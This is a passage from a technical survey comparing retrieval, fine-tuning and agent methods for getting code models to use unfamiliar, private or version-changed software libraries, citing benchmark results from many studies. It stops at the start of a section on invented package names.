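| Tasks from a simple prompt | 33.0% | 17.9% |
| Filtered, but not combined | 44.9% | 32.6% |
| Combined, but not filtered | 43.9% | 28.5% |
| Combined and filtered | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Combining tasks added about 3 points for each library with the filter, and more than 10 points without it. With the complete training data, the model came close to its score with oracle documentation for ndonnx (52.6%) and exceeded it for numba-cuda (25.0%). These results are much better than those in NovelAPIBench, where the training data contained only two tasks per function. PriCoder used 20,000 examples for the 179 functions and other components of ndonnx. However, some of the test tasks did not strictly require the library.

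PriCoder also harmed general abilities less than the adapters that Pletenev and colleagues trained. Across three models and two sets of ordinary programming problems, changes in pass@1 ranged from a 6.4-point loss to a 0.4-point gain.

The effect of training on a wider range of tools and languages remains largely untested. Zhang and colleagues trained on each library separately, as did Liu, Lu and colleagues in a further experiment with eight libraries. All of these libraries were for Python. Training on a wider range of tools might help a model read documentation better without teaching it the details of an unfamiliar tool, as training on other functions did in NovelAPIBench. Testing this would require training sets of equal size that cover different numbers of libraries and languages.

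### How errors in synthetic text enter the weights

Training raises the probability of whatever the text contains, whether or not it is correct. If a synthetic example calls a function that does not exist, the model becomes more likely to call it too. The risk is especially high for unfamiliar libraries, because the model that generates the examples may not have learned them either. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the complete ndonnx documentation and asked it for 200 tasks with solutions. Of these, 46% had obvious runtime errors, often because the code called nonexistent functions or used real ones incorrectly.

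PriCoder's filter checks that the code is valid Python, runs it against at least three tests, and then asks a language model whether the task is realistic and the solution does what it should. PriCoder filters each example before combining it with others, which helps keep errors from spreading. Removing the filter lowered pass@1 by 4 points for ndonnx and 7 points for numba-cuda. But the model that writes the solution also writes the tests, so both can contain the same misunderstanding.

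Prose is harder to check because a program cannot run it. Yang and colleagues give the writing model the source document, and Tang and colleagues also tell it to keep strictly to the text. Both measures should make invented details less common, but neither detects the ones that remain. Signatures are easier to get right because a program can copy them from the installed library, as in the cyclopts experiment, and insert them into fixed sentence patterns. This avoids invented parameters, but the text is less varied than a language model's.

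## Retrieval, fine-tuning and both on unfamiliar libraries

A fair comparison of retrieval and fine-tuning gives both methods the same source material and the same tasks. Most direct comparisons so far have used articles, stories and reports. Software is harder because the model has to turn retrieved or learned information into a program that runs.

### One corpus for every method

Jiang, Li and colleagues (*KOCO-BENCH*, 2026) collected the documentation, source code and usage examples of 11 software frameworks, which are large libraries that set the overall structure of a program. The corpus for each framework averages about 77,000 lines, and the largest has about 400,000. They chose mainly frameworks created since March 2024 because the training data of their main test model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ends in February 2024.

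The benchmark, KoCo-Bench, has 131 functions from real projects that use these frameworks. A model receives a signature and a description of what the function should do, writes the code, and passes only if every test succeeds. The benchmark also has 107 multiple-choice questions about frameworks for robots and for Huawei's Ascend processors.

For fine-tuning, the team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the raw text of the corpus for five epochs, once by adjusting every weight and once with a rank-16 adapter. For retrieval, a BM25 search added the top five results to the prompt. The code scores are averages over four domains, and the question scores are averages over two:

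| Method | Pass@1 | Tests passed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5% | 15.5% | 19.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.5% | 13.4% | 29.7% |
| LoRA | 6.5% | 13.0% | 26.7% |
| Retrieval | 7.4% | 18.9% | 30.3% |

None of the methods raised average pass@1, but the scores are too close to rank the methods. A pass rate p measured on n functions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.07 and n = 131, that is 2.2 percentage points, so chance could move a score by about 4 points in either direction.

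The averages are even less stable than this, because each domain counts equally however few functions it has. The model optimisation domain probably has 18 functions, since most of its scores are multiples of about 5.6%. The original model scored 22.2% there and all three methods scored 16.7%, apparently a difference of one function, which is worth 1.4 points in the overall average. If each method had solved one more function there, all three would have had a higher overall average than the original model.

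The order changed when Jiang and colleagues repeated the test, drawing ten varied solutions per function. Average pass@1 was 5.3% for the original model, 5.5% with LoRA, 6.6% with full fine-tuning and 6.9% with retrieval. The share of functions with at least one correct solution in ten was 8.4% for the original model and 14.5% with retrieval. These figures slightly favour retrieval, but they come from the same small set of functions.

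The improvement on the multiple-choice questions is clearer. Full fine-tuning and retrieval each added about 10 points, slightly more than the 8-point margin of error for 107 questions. LoRA's gain came almost entirely from the Ascend questions, where accuracy rose from 21.6% to 35.5%, while accuracy on the robot questions rose only from 17.6% to 17.9%. Training therefore gave the model some information about the frameworks that it could use to choose among several options but rarely to write code.

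Retrieval also had an advantage that the table does not show, because it searched the rest of the project as well as the framework, while the fine-tuned models had trained only on the framework. Even so, retrieval did not help much.

The errors help explain why. Invented functions and wrong arguments account for about a third of the original model's failures. In one task, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B called `compute_kl_divergence` on an object that has no such method. The next largest group is code that breaks the framework's rules about data. In one case, a function had to combine scores for each token of a language model's answers with a single score for each whole answer. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B treated the two kinds of scores as if they had the same shape, and the program crashed. The framework relies on this difference without stating it as a rule, so a search for the right function's signature would not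 reveal it.

The team also tried improved versions of both methods. Replacing BM25 with embedding search raised pass@1 with retrieval to 8.8%. For fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a task description for each function in the corpus, and the model learned to produce the code from the description. This raised pass@1 to 8.9%, with most of the improvement in one domain, frameworks for building agents. The result is consistent with the evidence that questions and tasks make better training data than raw text, but the sample is again too small to be conclusive.

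### Larger corpora and a second library

KoCo-Bench also offers some evidence on how the methods scale with corpus size. With full fine-tuning and LoRA, models passed a smaller share of tests on frameworks with a larger corpus, while with retrieval, corpus size made no difference. The amount of text therefore probably matters for training. The comparison is between different frameworks, and those with more text may be harder, but harder frameworks should also have lowered the scores with retrieval.

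A company may want one model to learn several libraries in turn. Jiang and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on one framework, then on another, and tested it on projects built with the first. Pass@1 stayed at 7.1% when both frameworks came from the same domain, but fell to 3.6% when they came from different domains.

Those two figures match two successes and one success in 28 functions, or four and two in 56, so by themselves they are weak evidence of forgetting. They agree with the larger experiments on factual questions, in which learning new facts damaged knowledge of old ones. Separate adapters for each library would avoid the problem, but a program that uses two unfamiliar libraries might need both adapters at once.

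### Training a model to use documentation

Fine-tuning can also teach a model how to use the text that a search returns. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, proposed training on prompts that resemble those of a retrieval system, including the irrelevant passages. A developer prepares the training data as follows:

1. Choose a question and the document that contains its answer, the oracle document.
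2. Add distractors. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses four per question, often taken at random from the documents for other questions.
3. Remove the oracle document from some of the examples, so that only distractors remain.
4. Have a strong model write an answer that quotes the relevant part of the oracle document, reasons from it step by step, and ends with the final answer.
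5. Fine-tune the model to produce this answer from the question and the documents.

For the audio filter in diffusers, the prompt might contain the entries for `kaiser_sinc_filter1d` and four other functions. The training answer would quote the filter's parameter list, match `cutoff` and `half_width` to the values in the task, and give the call. After training on many examples about different functions, the model should be better at finding the useful entry and ignoring the others.

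*A Comparison of LLM Finetuning Methods & Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains that removing the oracle document from some training examples makes the model rely on its own knowledge. This makes sense if the model can learn the subject during training. With unfamiliar software, however, the training answer may use a function that is in neither the prompt nor the model's memory, so the model could learn to guess whenever a search fails. To teach it to abstain instead, a developer could change the answer in these examples to a statement that the documentation is missing.

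*Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Béchard and Marquez Ayala, 2024) describes an early industrial system that similarly combined training and retrieval. The system is part of a ServiceNow product that turns a plain-English request into a workflow, a list of steps that software carries out automatically, such as creating a record or sending an email. There are tens of thousands of possible steps, and customers can add their own, so a model cannot learn them all in advance.

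The team trained LoRA adapters for StarCoderBase models with 1 to 15.5 billion weights on 2,867 workflows. In one version, the prompt contained only the user's request. In the other, a search also suggested names of steps and database tables, both during training and in use. On 157 realistic requests, the share of invented names was:

| Version | Invented steps | Invented tables |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 13.7% to 16.0% | 19.2% to 21.4% |
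| Fine-tuning with retrieval | 1.7% to 7.2% | 1.6% to 4.4% |

The models invented far fewer names with retrieval but were not much better at choosing the right steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the overlap between generated and correct steps was 66.9% without retrieval and 67.2% with it. Retrieval did help this model choose the event that starts a workflow, raising its accuracy from 54.7% to 66.4%.

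Béchard and Marquez Ayala also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on workflows from five other deployments, where 7% to 76% of the steps were absent from the training data. With suggestions in the prompt, the model invented 1.8% of steps and 6.6% of tables. Without them, it invented 42.8% of tables but only 2.0% of steps. It used steps from its training data instead, and the overlap with the correct steps fell from 71.4% to 62.9%. A model can therefore have a low rate of invention because it outputs only what it saw in training.

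### Functions absent from the training data

StarCoderBase is an old model, and the workflow study did not separate the effects of training and retrieval. NovelAPIBench allows a cleaner test. Liu and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,502 tasks covering 722 functions, then tested them on 348 tasks covering 178 other functions.

In ordinary fine-tuning, each training prompt contained only the task. For RAFT, the team added the complete documentation of the right function and two others in random order, and left out the right function's entry in about a fifth of the examples. Unlike the original method, their version used plain code as the training answer, without quotations or reasoning. In both cases, the model learned to produce the same solutions. Pass@1 on the new functions was:

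| Training | Without documentation | With oracle documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% |

With documentation, ordinary fine-tuning added 11.5 points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 16) and RAFT added 14.1 (about 9 to 19), so both gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. RAFT solved only nine more tasks than ordinary fine-tuning, and the team trained each version once, so it is unclear which is better.

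The benchmark excludes tasks that the original model could solve unaided, which explains the model's 0.3% score. The model would have scored poorly on these functions even without this filter, which removed only 184 of 2,329 candidates.

The trained models scored low without documentation because learning to use 722 functions taught them almost nothing about the names and parameters of 178 others. A new function's name and parameters rarely follow from those of related functions.

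The models did learn to rely on the documented function. The original model wrote its own replacement instead of using that function in 24 of the 348 tasks, compared with one after either kind of training. In one task, a program had to remove login details from a request and report an error if any were missing. The original model wrote its own code to remove the fields. After ordinary fine-tuning, it called the documented function, `get_and_pop_keys`, and converted that function's error into the type the task required.

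With documentation in the prompt, the original model failed 100 tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning corrected 57 of them and RAFT corrected 69, including many errors in the code around the call to the target function. Ordinary fine-tuning also broke 17 tasks that the original model had solved, and RAFT broke 20. Some of the corrections may reflect the benchmark's rules, which fail any solution that avoids the target function even if it works. But the 24 tasks where this happened can explain fewer than half of the corrections for either method.

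The results suggest that documentation supplies the details of each function and training improves the model's ability to use them. An adapter trained to use retrieved documentation might not need retraining each time a library changes, because the changing details would be in the index.

Two conditions of the test limit this conclusion. The functions were new to the adapters, but they came from the same 20 libraries as the training tasks, so the adapters may have learned conventions that those libraries share. The models also received the correct entry directly, so the test does not show whether the gain would hold with an ordinary search, which can miss the correct entry or return distractors.

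### When the right pages are not enough

A private library, one that a company uses internally, is an obvious case for retrieval, because its functions do not appear in public training data. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the PriCoder training method, turned to fine-tuning after finding that documentation alone left most tasks unsolved. They used ndonnx and numba-cuda as stand-ins for private libraries. Their oracle documentation contained the signature and a description of every function that a task required. Pass@1 without and with this documentation was:

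| Model | ndonnx | numba-cuda |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 30.4% | 8.1% → 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 20.4% → 38.1% | 10.6% → 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2% → 37.9% | 30.0% → 39.0% |

Even DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, solved fewer than 40% of the tasks for either ndonnx or numba-cuda. These scores are far below the 71.3% that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached with documentation in NovelAPIBench. Much of the gap probably arises because a NovelAPIBench task centres on one new function, while the ndonnx tasks require an average of 4.6 functions and the numba-cuda tasks 6.7, so a model must also work out how the output of one function fits the input of the next.

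The documentation also had no usage examples, which were the most helpful part of an entry in NovelAPIBench. The private-library results therefore show that signatures and descriptions alone are not enough. A company might gain a lot from adding examples to its documentation before it considers training a model.

PriCoder raised pass rates by 14 to 32 points across three models, both libraries and different numbers of attempts per task. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Execution*, achieved similar results on the same tasks without changing any weights. Their system, MemCoder, runs each program that the model writes. It stores working programs as examples in a searchable memory, along with short notes that a language model writes about the mistakes in failed ones.

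Later prompts contain the ordinary documentation, plus examples and notes for the functions that the search finds. They also include examples of functions that work together, and solutions or warnings from similar tasks. One note is an instruction to convert raw data with `ndonnx.asarray` before passing it to a comparison function.

Adding the memory to retrieval raised pass@1 by 18.4 points on average across five models, two libraries and three search methods. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the best results were 51.4% for ndonnx and 35.0% for numba-cuda. PriCoder's adapters scored slightly lower on ndonnx and slightly higher on numba-cuda.

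MemCoder had an important advantage over PriCoder because its notes came from running the benchmark's own tests on earlier tasks, while PriCoder had to generate its own practice tasks and tests. Some of MemCoder's improvement also came from tasks that resembled each other. With Llama 3.1 8B and numba-cuda, it raised pass@1 from 6.3% to 46.0%, but only to 15.9% when Li and colleagues removed the memory of earlier tasks. A company that tests its code regularly would have similar feedback, but the benefit would depend on how often its programmers face similar problems.

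### Agents that look things up

On KoCo-Bench, the best coding agent did much better than either a single search or fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average pass@1 of 6.1% when it answered directly. The same model reached 34.2% inside Anthropic's agent Claude Code, with access to the project and the corpus. There it used an average of 619,923 tokens per task, about 350 times the 1,760 it used when answering directly.

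The 34.2% depends heavily on one small domain, frameworks for building retrieval systems. Claude Code scored 62.5% there, probably five functions out of eight, while every model that answered directly scored zero. If each function counted equally, the overall result would be closer to 28%, still about four times the score of the model alone.

Agents do not always help. Jiang and colleagues also tested two open-source agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the agents scored 4.5% and 3.6%, slightly below the model's 5.2% without an agent, and they often lost track of the task or repeated the same searches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they scored 18.5% and 17.5%. The results therefore depend on both the model and the agent. They do not isolate the value of looking things up, because agents can also test and revise their code.

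Newer models can write correct programs with libraries they have never seen. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, from September 2026, agents received libraries that other agents had just written, so no model could have learned them in training. Depending on the library, their programs passed 84.1% to 86.6% of the tests. Without any library they passed 86.4%, because the researchers had chosen problems that agents could solve from scratch. The high pass rate shows that the unfamiliar libraries did little harm, but it doesn't show that the agents understood them well.

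Agents often rewrote features that the library already had, and even with established, human-written libraries their programs were much longer than an expert's. In a sample of programs with too much code, the researchers attributed the excess code to rigid or awkward interfaces in 64% of cases and to missing features in 14%. More reasoning mainly made the programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna more correct.

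Searching also takes a lot of computation. *CodeGrep* (2026) describes an agent that uses a 30-billion-parameter model to fix reported bugs in real software. The agent needs an average of 23 rounds and 631,000 tokens per solved problem, and it spends much of this finding the right file. The researchers trained a separate model to do the searching, but better search results did not steadily lead to more fixes or lower resource use. They helped only above a certain level of precision.

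Small models can do better with an index prepared in advance than by searching the code themselves. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (2026) used a language model to turn a scientific codebase called IPPL into an index of explanations and structural information. With this index, a model with 9 billion weights averaged 0.795 on 100 questions about the code, higher than the same model scored when searching the code through Claude Code. However, the substantial preparation must be repeated whenever the code changes, and the test covered only answering questions, which is easier than writing programs.

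Documentation may add little once an agent can read the source code. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), agents fixed bugs in code they were given. In one comparison of 43 tasks, a weak model solved 14 with only the bug report and 11 when a description of the code was added. In another, the agent solved one task only with compact documentation and five only without it. These differences could be due to chance, but no setting showed a benefit. Longer descriptions tended to make agents rewrite whole files instead of correcting a few lines. The finding may not extend from repairing code to calling a large library whose source is hard to search or unavailable.

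Agents with access to documentation do not always open it. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined records of real programming sessions and found that Claude Code interacted with documentation at least once in 62.6% of 380 sessions, and OpenAI's Codex in 37.2% of 43. The samples are not representative enough to rank the two products, and an interaction can mean writing documentation as well as reading it. Human programmers typically read a page, apply it and then check the result. The study found that agents consulted documentation, but it found no evidence that they then checked the result.

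## Getting the version right

Many of the functions in the experiments so far were new to the model. A function that has changed since the model's training poses a different problem, because the model was trained on a large amount of code that calls the older version. The documentation in the prompt then has to override that training.

### One function in two releases

When a library replaces a function, the argument order can change along with the name. PyTorch's least-squares function, for example, finds the x that brings matrix A times x as close as possible to matrix B. In PyTorch 1.8, the call is `torch.lstsq(B, A)`. The developers deprecated this function in version 1.9, so it still worked, but they advised against using it and planned to remove it. Its replacement, `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)`, takes the arguments in the opposite order.

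A model trained mostly on older code can make two mistakes here. It can write `torch.lstsq`, which fails in current releases because the developers removed it, or it can combine the new name with the old argument order. In the second case, `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)` runs without an error but solves the reverse problem and returns 0.5.

The newest interface is not always the right one either. Many projects pin their libraries to a fixed version so that an update cannot break anything. A project pinned to PyTorch 1.8 needs `torch.lstsq`, because `torch.linalg.lstsq` does not exist in that version. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 dependency lists from public projects and found that many pinned releases were several years old. The right answer therefore depends on the project, so training a model on the latest documentation would help some users and mislead others.

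### What current models know about versions

LibEvoBench, which Cipollone and colleagues built from PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, measures what models know about library versions without using tools or extended reasoning. The table lists the best model from each family, plus GPT-5.5. "Unchanged" functions were the same in every release the benchmark covers.

| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Overall score |
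|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 67.9 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, minus penalties for uneven results across releases and for answers that would be right in a different release. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. For GPT-5.4, the mean is about 89 and the penalties are 2.0 and 1.0 points.

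Telling a model which version to use did not help. In one task, models had to fill in a missing call in real code. A description of what the function does, without its name, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but adding the version number changed some answers and left accuracy about the same. When models had to recall a whole signature, generally 6% to 14% of the parameters they gave belonged to another version. Extended reasoning raised the scores of the three models tested with it, but the gap between unchanged and changed functions still widened toward the newest releases.

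Models score lower when a whole program has to run. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) checks version-specific Python programs with hidden tests, and Ashik and colleagues put the best models' success rate at 48% to 51%. Those models are now more than a year old. A newer benchmark in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) runs each program under both an old and a new version of a library. It leaves out tasks where the generated program passed under both, since they don't test whether a model can tell the versions apart.

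### When the update is in the prompt

Ashik and colleagues tested whether models follow an update placed in the prompt. They collected 270 changes released after December 2023 in eight Python libraries and gave them to 11 models whose training data ended before then. Of these changes, 45 replaced an old function, 128 modified an existing one, and 97 added a new one.

Compared with a short description alone, full documentation raised the share of examples that made some use of the change from 74.6% to 92.9%, and the share of those that ran from 42.6% to 66.4%. The team then also told the models to reason step by step and to check their own code against the documentation. This raised the share that ran to 73.9%, a relative gain of 11%, and most of it came from the self-check. The table combines both measures and gives the share of all examples that used the change and ran:

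| Type of change | Description only | With full documentation | With reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for an old function | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Change to an existing function | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| New function | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| All | 34% | 58% | 67% |

Changes to existing functions were the hardest, even with full documentation. The function's name stays the same, so the model tends to call it the old way. This fits NovelAPIBench's finding that signatures matter most for changed functions. Replacements were easier, partly because many are older functions that the models had already learned.

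Documentation sometimes made results worse. For changes to existing functions, 44 of CodeLlama-13B's 128 examples both used the change and ran when the model had no documentation, but only 17 did when it had documentation. Adding the self-check then raised the number to 77.

Complete reversion to the old interface was fairly rare under the best prompt. In 195 of 2,970 examples, the model did not apply the change properly. It ignored the change in 82 of these, used only the old function in 32, and mixed old and new in 24. GPT-4o mini, for example, received the documentation for `numpy.unique_values` but wrote `unique_values = np.unique(array)`, which calls the older function and uses the new one's name for a variable.

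Another 781 examples used the change but did not run. About a quarter of these had wrong parameters, while nearly half had faults unrelated to the update, such as syntax errors. In one case GPT-4o mini chose the right function, `scipy.integrate.cubature`, but specified the rule as "genz-malek", apparently a misspelling of "genz-malik". All 11 models are old and most are small, so current models may well follow updates more reliably.

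### Running code with deprecated functions

A program can pass its tests and still call deprecated functions, which are due to be removed. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores programs in two ways. Lenient scoring accepts any program that passes, while strict scoring also requires it to avoid deprecated functions.

The team used Llama 3.1 8B to compare three ways of adapting a model to a set of library versions. The first was retrieval of documentation and examples. The second was what they call a mixture of experts, in which each expert is a LoRA adapter trained for a group of versions, such as PyTorch before 1.10, and a gate chooses which adapters to use. The third was a memory that stores the model's internal signals for typical uses of particular versions and loads them before the model answers.

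On the main set of 335 tasks that required new code, none of the methods made much difference. The original model solved 14.6%, and the methods raised that to between 14.9% and 15.2%, or one or two more tasks. On 334 migration tasks, in which the model converts a working program to other versions, the memory raised pass@1 from 42.5% to 48.2%, while retrieval reached 44.0% and the adapters 43.4%.

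The strict and lenient scores come from smaller sets of 82 tasks, so the table gives the number solved:

| Method | New code, strict | New code, lenient | Migration, strict | Migration, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 | 25 | 35 | 53 |
| Retrieval | 20 | 23 | 36 | 55 |
| Adapters | 22 | 26 | 41 | 66 |
| Memory | 19 | 27 | 37 | 61 |

The adapters did best under strict scoring, but their lead of four tasks on new code could easily be due to chance. Their gain in migration was larger. They solved 13 more tasks than the original model under lenient scoring but only six more under strict scoring, so the number of working programs that used deprecated functions rose from 18 to 25.

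Better adaptation can produce both more working code and more deprecated calls, because the tests check a program's results, and a deprecated function gives correct results until the developers remove it. In migration, the prompt already contains the old function, so leaving it there is often the easiest way to get a working program. An adapter trained on code for a particular version may reinforce this, since real projects from that period also used the function.

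The adapters also had trouble with unfamiliar combinations of versions. When the team randomly changed the versions of up to five libraries, the model with adapters solved 73 of 215 migration tasks, compared with 78 for the original model, 87 with retrieval and 98 with the memory. In one failure, a task needed version 1.12.0 of the `datasets` library, but the gate chose an adapter trained on version 1.1.3, and the model wrote arguments that no longer worked. With retrieval, the model made different mistakes. For example, when a task asked for both the skewness and the kurtosis of some data, it called the skewness function twice, probably because it was copying a retrieved example.

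### When the model chooses the version

A model that sets up a new project has to choose library versions as well as functions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number next to each imported library. The typical version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's training cutoff. For Qwen3.5-397B, whose cutoff is January 2026, the median version was released in June 2023. Older versions have had more time to appear in tutorials and dependency lists, so they probably dominate the training data.

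These choices often fail before the program starts. Many older packages need a Python component called `distutils`, which Python 3.12 no longer includes. Models also specify versions that don't exist. Several specified version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, which uses four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks included a version with a publicly known security flaw.

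To find out whether the versions or the code were at fault, Wang and colleagues left the code unchanged and tried neighbouring releases of the libraries. This fixed 17% to 55% of the installation failures they tested. They then supplied recent versions in the prompt, choosing ones without known flaws where possible. The share of programs that installed and passed an automatic check of names and types rose from 16–77%, depending on the model, to 79–92%. The share that passed their tests rose for every model except GPT-5.4, which was already doing well and fell from 48.6% to 46.7%.

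Retrieving signatures for those versions added very little. The study's text gives compatibility gains of 0.10 to 2.05 points, but its results table shows changes from −1.11 to +2.38 points. The share of programs that passed their tests fell for six of the ten models.

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their BM25 search used the programming question as its query, and a question describes a goal rather than the functions that achieve it, so many of the 20 retrieved signatures may have been irrelevant. A signature from one version can also conflict with what the model learned about another. Most models also had little room to improve, since they already scored close to 90% on the compatibility check. The result does not contradict the large gains that Ashik and colleagues found, because their prompts always contained the page for the right function.

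### Keeping old and new documentation apart

An index that contains several versions of a library creates a new kind of distractor. Two versions of the same entry share nearly all their words, so an ordinary search ranks them close together, and the model may follow the wrong one. A system can avoid this by filtering the index before it searches:

1. Label every entry with the releases it applies to. The entry for `torch.linalg.lstsq` would start at version 1.9.
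2. Read the library's version from the user's computer or from the project's dependency list.
3. Search only the entries that apply to that version.

A function that has not changed needs only one entry with a wide range of versions, so the index does not have to store a full copy of the documentation for each release.

Inoue, Yoshida and colleagues (2026), in *Database-Augmented RAG for Automated Repair of REST API Misuses*, tested a related approach with separate indexes for old and new documentation. They collected 21 pieces of code that used outdated web interfaces from SwitchBot, which makes smart home devices, and Fitbit. When SwitchBot moved from version 1.0 to 1.1, for example, the web address changed and each request needed three more values, called `sign`, `t` and `nonce`, in addition to the login token. GPT-4o tried to repair each piece of code five times, and the table gives the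 average number of successful repairs:

| Documentation | Repaired, out of 21 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web links, no index | 11.4 | 54.3% |
| Old version only | 4.4 | 21.0% |
| New version only | 18.0 | 85.7% |
| Both versions in one index | 17.0 | 81.0% |
| Both versions in separate indexes | 17.8 | 84.8% |
| Four indexes, with text and code also separate | 18.6 | 88.6% |

The clearest result is that an outdated index does harm. With only the old documentation, GPT-4o made fewer than half as many repairs as it did with web links, and it repaired none of the nine cases that needed new header values as well as a new address. The last four rows differ by at most 1.6 cases. The four-index system could also retrieve up to 60 passages from each index, so it may have done better simply because the prompt contained more text. For most projects, an index limited to the right version is simpler and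 probably works about as well. The old documentation can still help in repair work by showing what the existing code was meant to do.

### Training a model to follow updates

In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow an update in the prompt even when it contradicts their earlier training. They took changes from the release notes of libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch, had GPT-4 write matching old and new code, and had experts check them. In each of the roughly 2,000 resulting exercises, the model receives the old code and a description of the change, and has to rewrite the code for the new version.

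The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and a program scores them. An answer that is not valid Python gets −2. Any other answer gets:

reward = 3.5s − 1.5

Here s is the similarity between the answer and the correct code, from 0 to 1. A perfect answer gets a reward of 2, and one with a similarity of 0.8 gets 1.3. The model writes eight answers to each exercise, and training makes the better ones more likely. If only exact matches counted, eight nearly correct answers would all get the same score and the model would learn nothing from them. In one comparison, the reward based on similarity raised pass@1 by 7.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for a reward based on exact matches.

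The weight changes come from DoRA, a variant of LoRA, at rank 64. The team tested the models on CodeUpdateArena, a set of programming tasks built around invented changes to real functions, with the description of each change in the prompt. HumanEval+ measures ordinary programming. The pass@1 results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were:

| Training | CodeUpdateArena | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 84.1% |
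| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| ReCode | 78.7% | 81.7% |

ReCode brought the model slightly above Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (75.7%). A weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, improved from 59.1% to 63.6% with ReCode but fell to 53.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. The changes in the test were invented, so the models cannot have learned them in training and must have become better at using the descriptions. However, the prompt always contained the correct description, so the test does not show how a model trained this way responds when a search returns the wrong version.

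### Making a model forget old functions

Unlearning tries to remove the old habit itself, by training a model to assign a lower probability to deprecated calls. The difficulty is that a model that avoids the old function does not necessarily choose the right new one. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, address this with a method called CURE, which adds a second term to the loss:

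loss = −log σ(n − o)

n is the average log-probability per token of the code with the new function, and o is the same for the old one. σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If n is −0.5 and o is −0.2, the model prefers the old code and the loss is 0.85. If the two values are swapped, the loss falls to 0.55. Training therefore rewards the model for preferring the new function in the same place.

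Tran and colleagues used the pairs of old and new functions that Wang, Huang and colleagues had collected in 2024. The table shows what StarCoder2-3B wrote in code where programmers had originally used the old function:

| Training | Old function | Correct replacement | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 7.2% | 35.4% |
| Unlearning alone | 11.7% | 18.6% | 69.7% |
| CURE | 4.2% | 51.6% | 44.2% |

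These examples were part of the training data, and the team checked only the function names, without running the code. Before training, the four models tested wrote deprecated calls only 4.9% to 10.8% of the time in unseen code that already used current functions, so training had less to improve. The same version of CURE lowered pass@1 on HumanEval, a general programming test, by 1.4 to 2.8 points.

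Unlearning can also damage knowledge of other functions, so *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) tests for this separately. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, its benchmark covers 81 functions to forget and 3,995 that the model should still be able to use. A more basic drawback is that projects pinned to an older release still need the old functions. Unlearning therefore suits a team that has moved all its code to the new version, but not a general assistant.

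### The work of keeping up

Each new release of a library requires different work depending on where the system keeps its facts:

| Event | Index | Adapter that stores a library's interface | Adapter trained to follow documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release | Add and relabel the changed entries | Write and check new examples, train, test again | Usually nothing |
| Project uses an older release | Filter by version | Keep a separate adapter for that release | Nothing |
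| Switch to another base model | Keep the index | Train every adapter again | Train once again |
| Each question | Search, and a longer prompt | No search | Search, and a longer prompt |

A company that uses ten libraries, each with four releases a year, would update its index 40 times a year or train up to 40 adapters. Indexing a page takes little computation, whereas PriCoder needed 20,000 training examples to teach a model one library. Each new adapter also needs testing, because it may make the model worse at something it could do before. Combinations of library versions add to the work. The benchmark by Wu, Chen and colleagues has 601 environments, built from 202 versions of 36 libraries. Training adapters for groups of versions avoids the need for one per environment, but the system then has to choose the right ones, and running two at a time makes generation take about 1.2 times as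 long.

Switching to a closely related base model may not require retraining. Wu, Chen and colleagues trained adapters on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and used them unchanged with the instruction-tuned version. With these adapters, the model solved 14.9% of the tasks with new code and 43.4% of the migration tasks, compared with 15.2% and 40.4% for adapters trained directly on the instruction-tuned version. An adapter does not normally fit a model with matrices of a different size, so moving to a larger model means training again.

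## Invented package names

Calling a function that does not exist usually produces an error message, but an invented package name can do more harm because an attacker may have registered it. Package names are the main case in which fine-tuning has beaten retrieval, though the fine-tuned models became worse at programming.

### How an invented name becomes an attack

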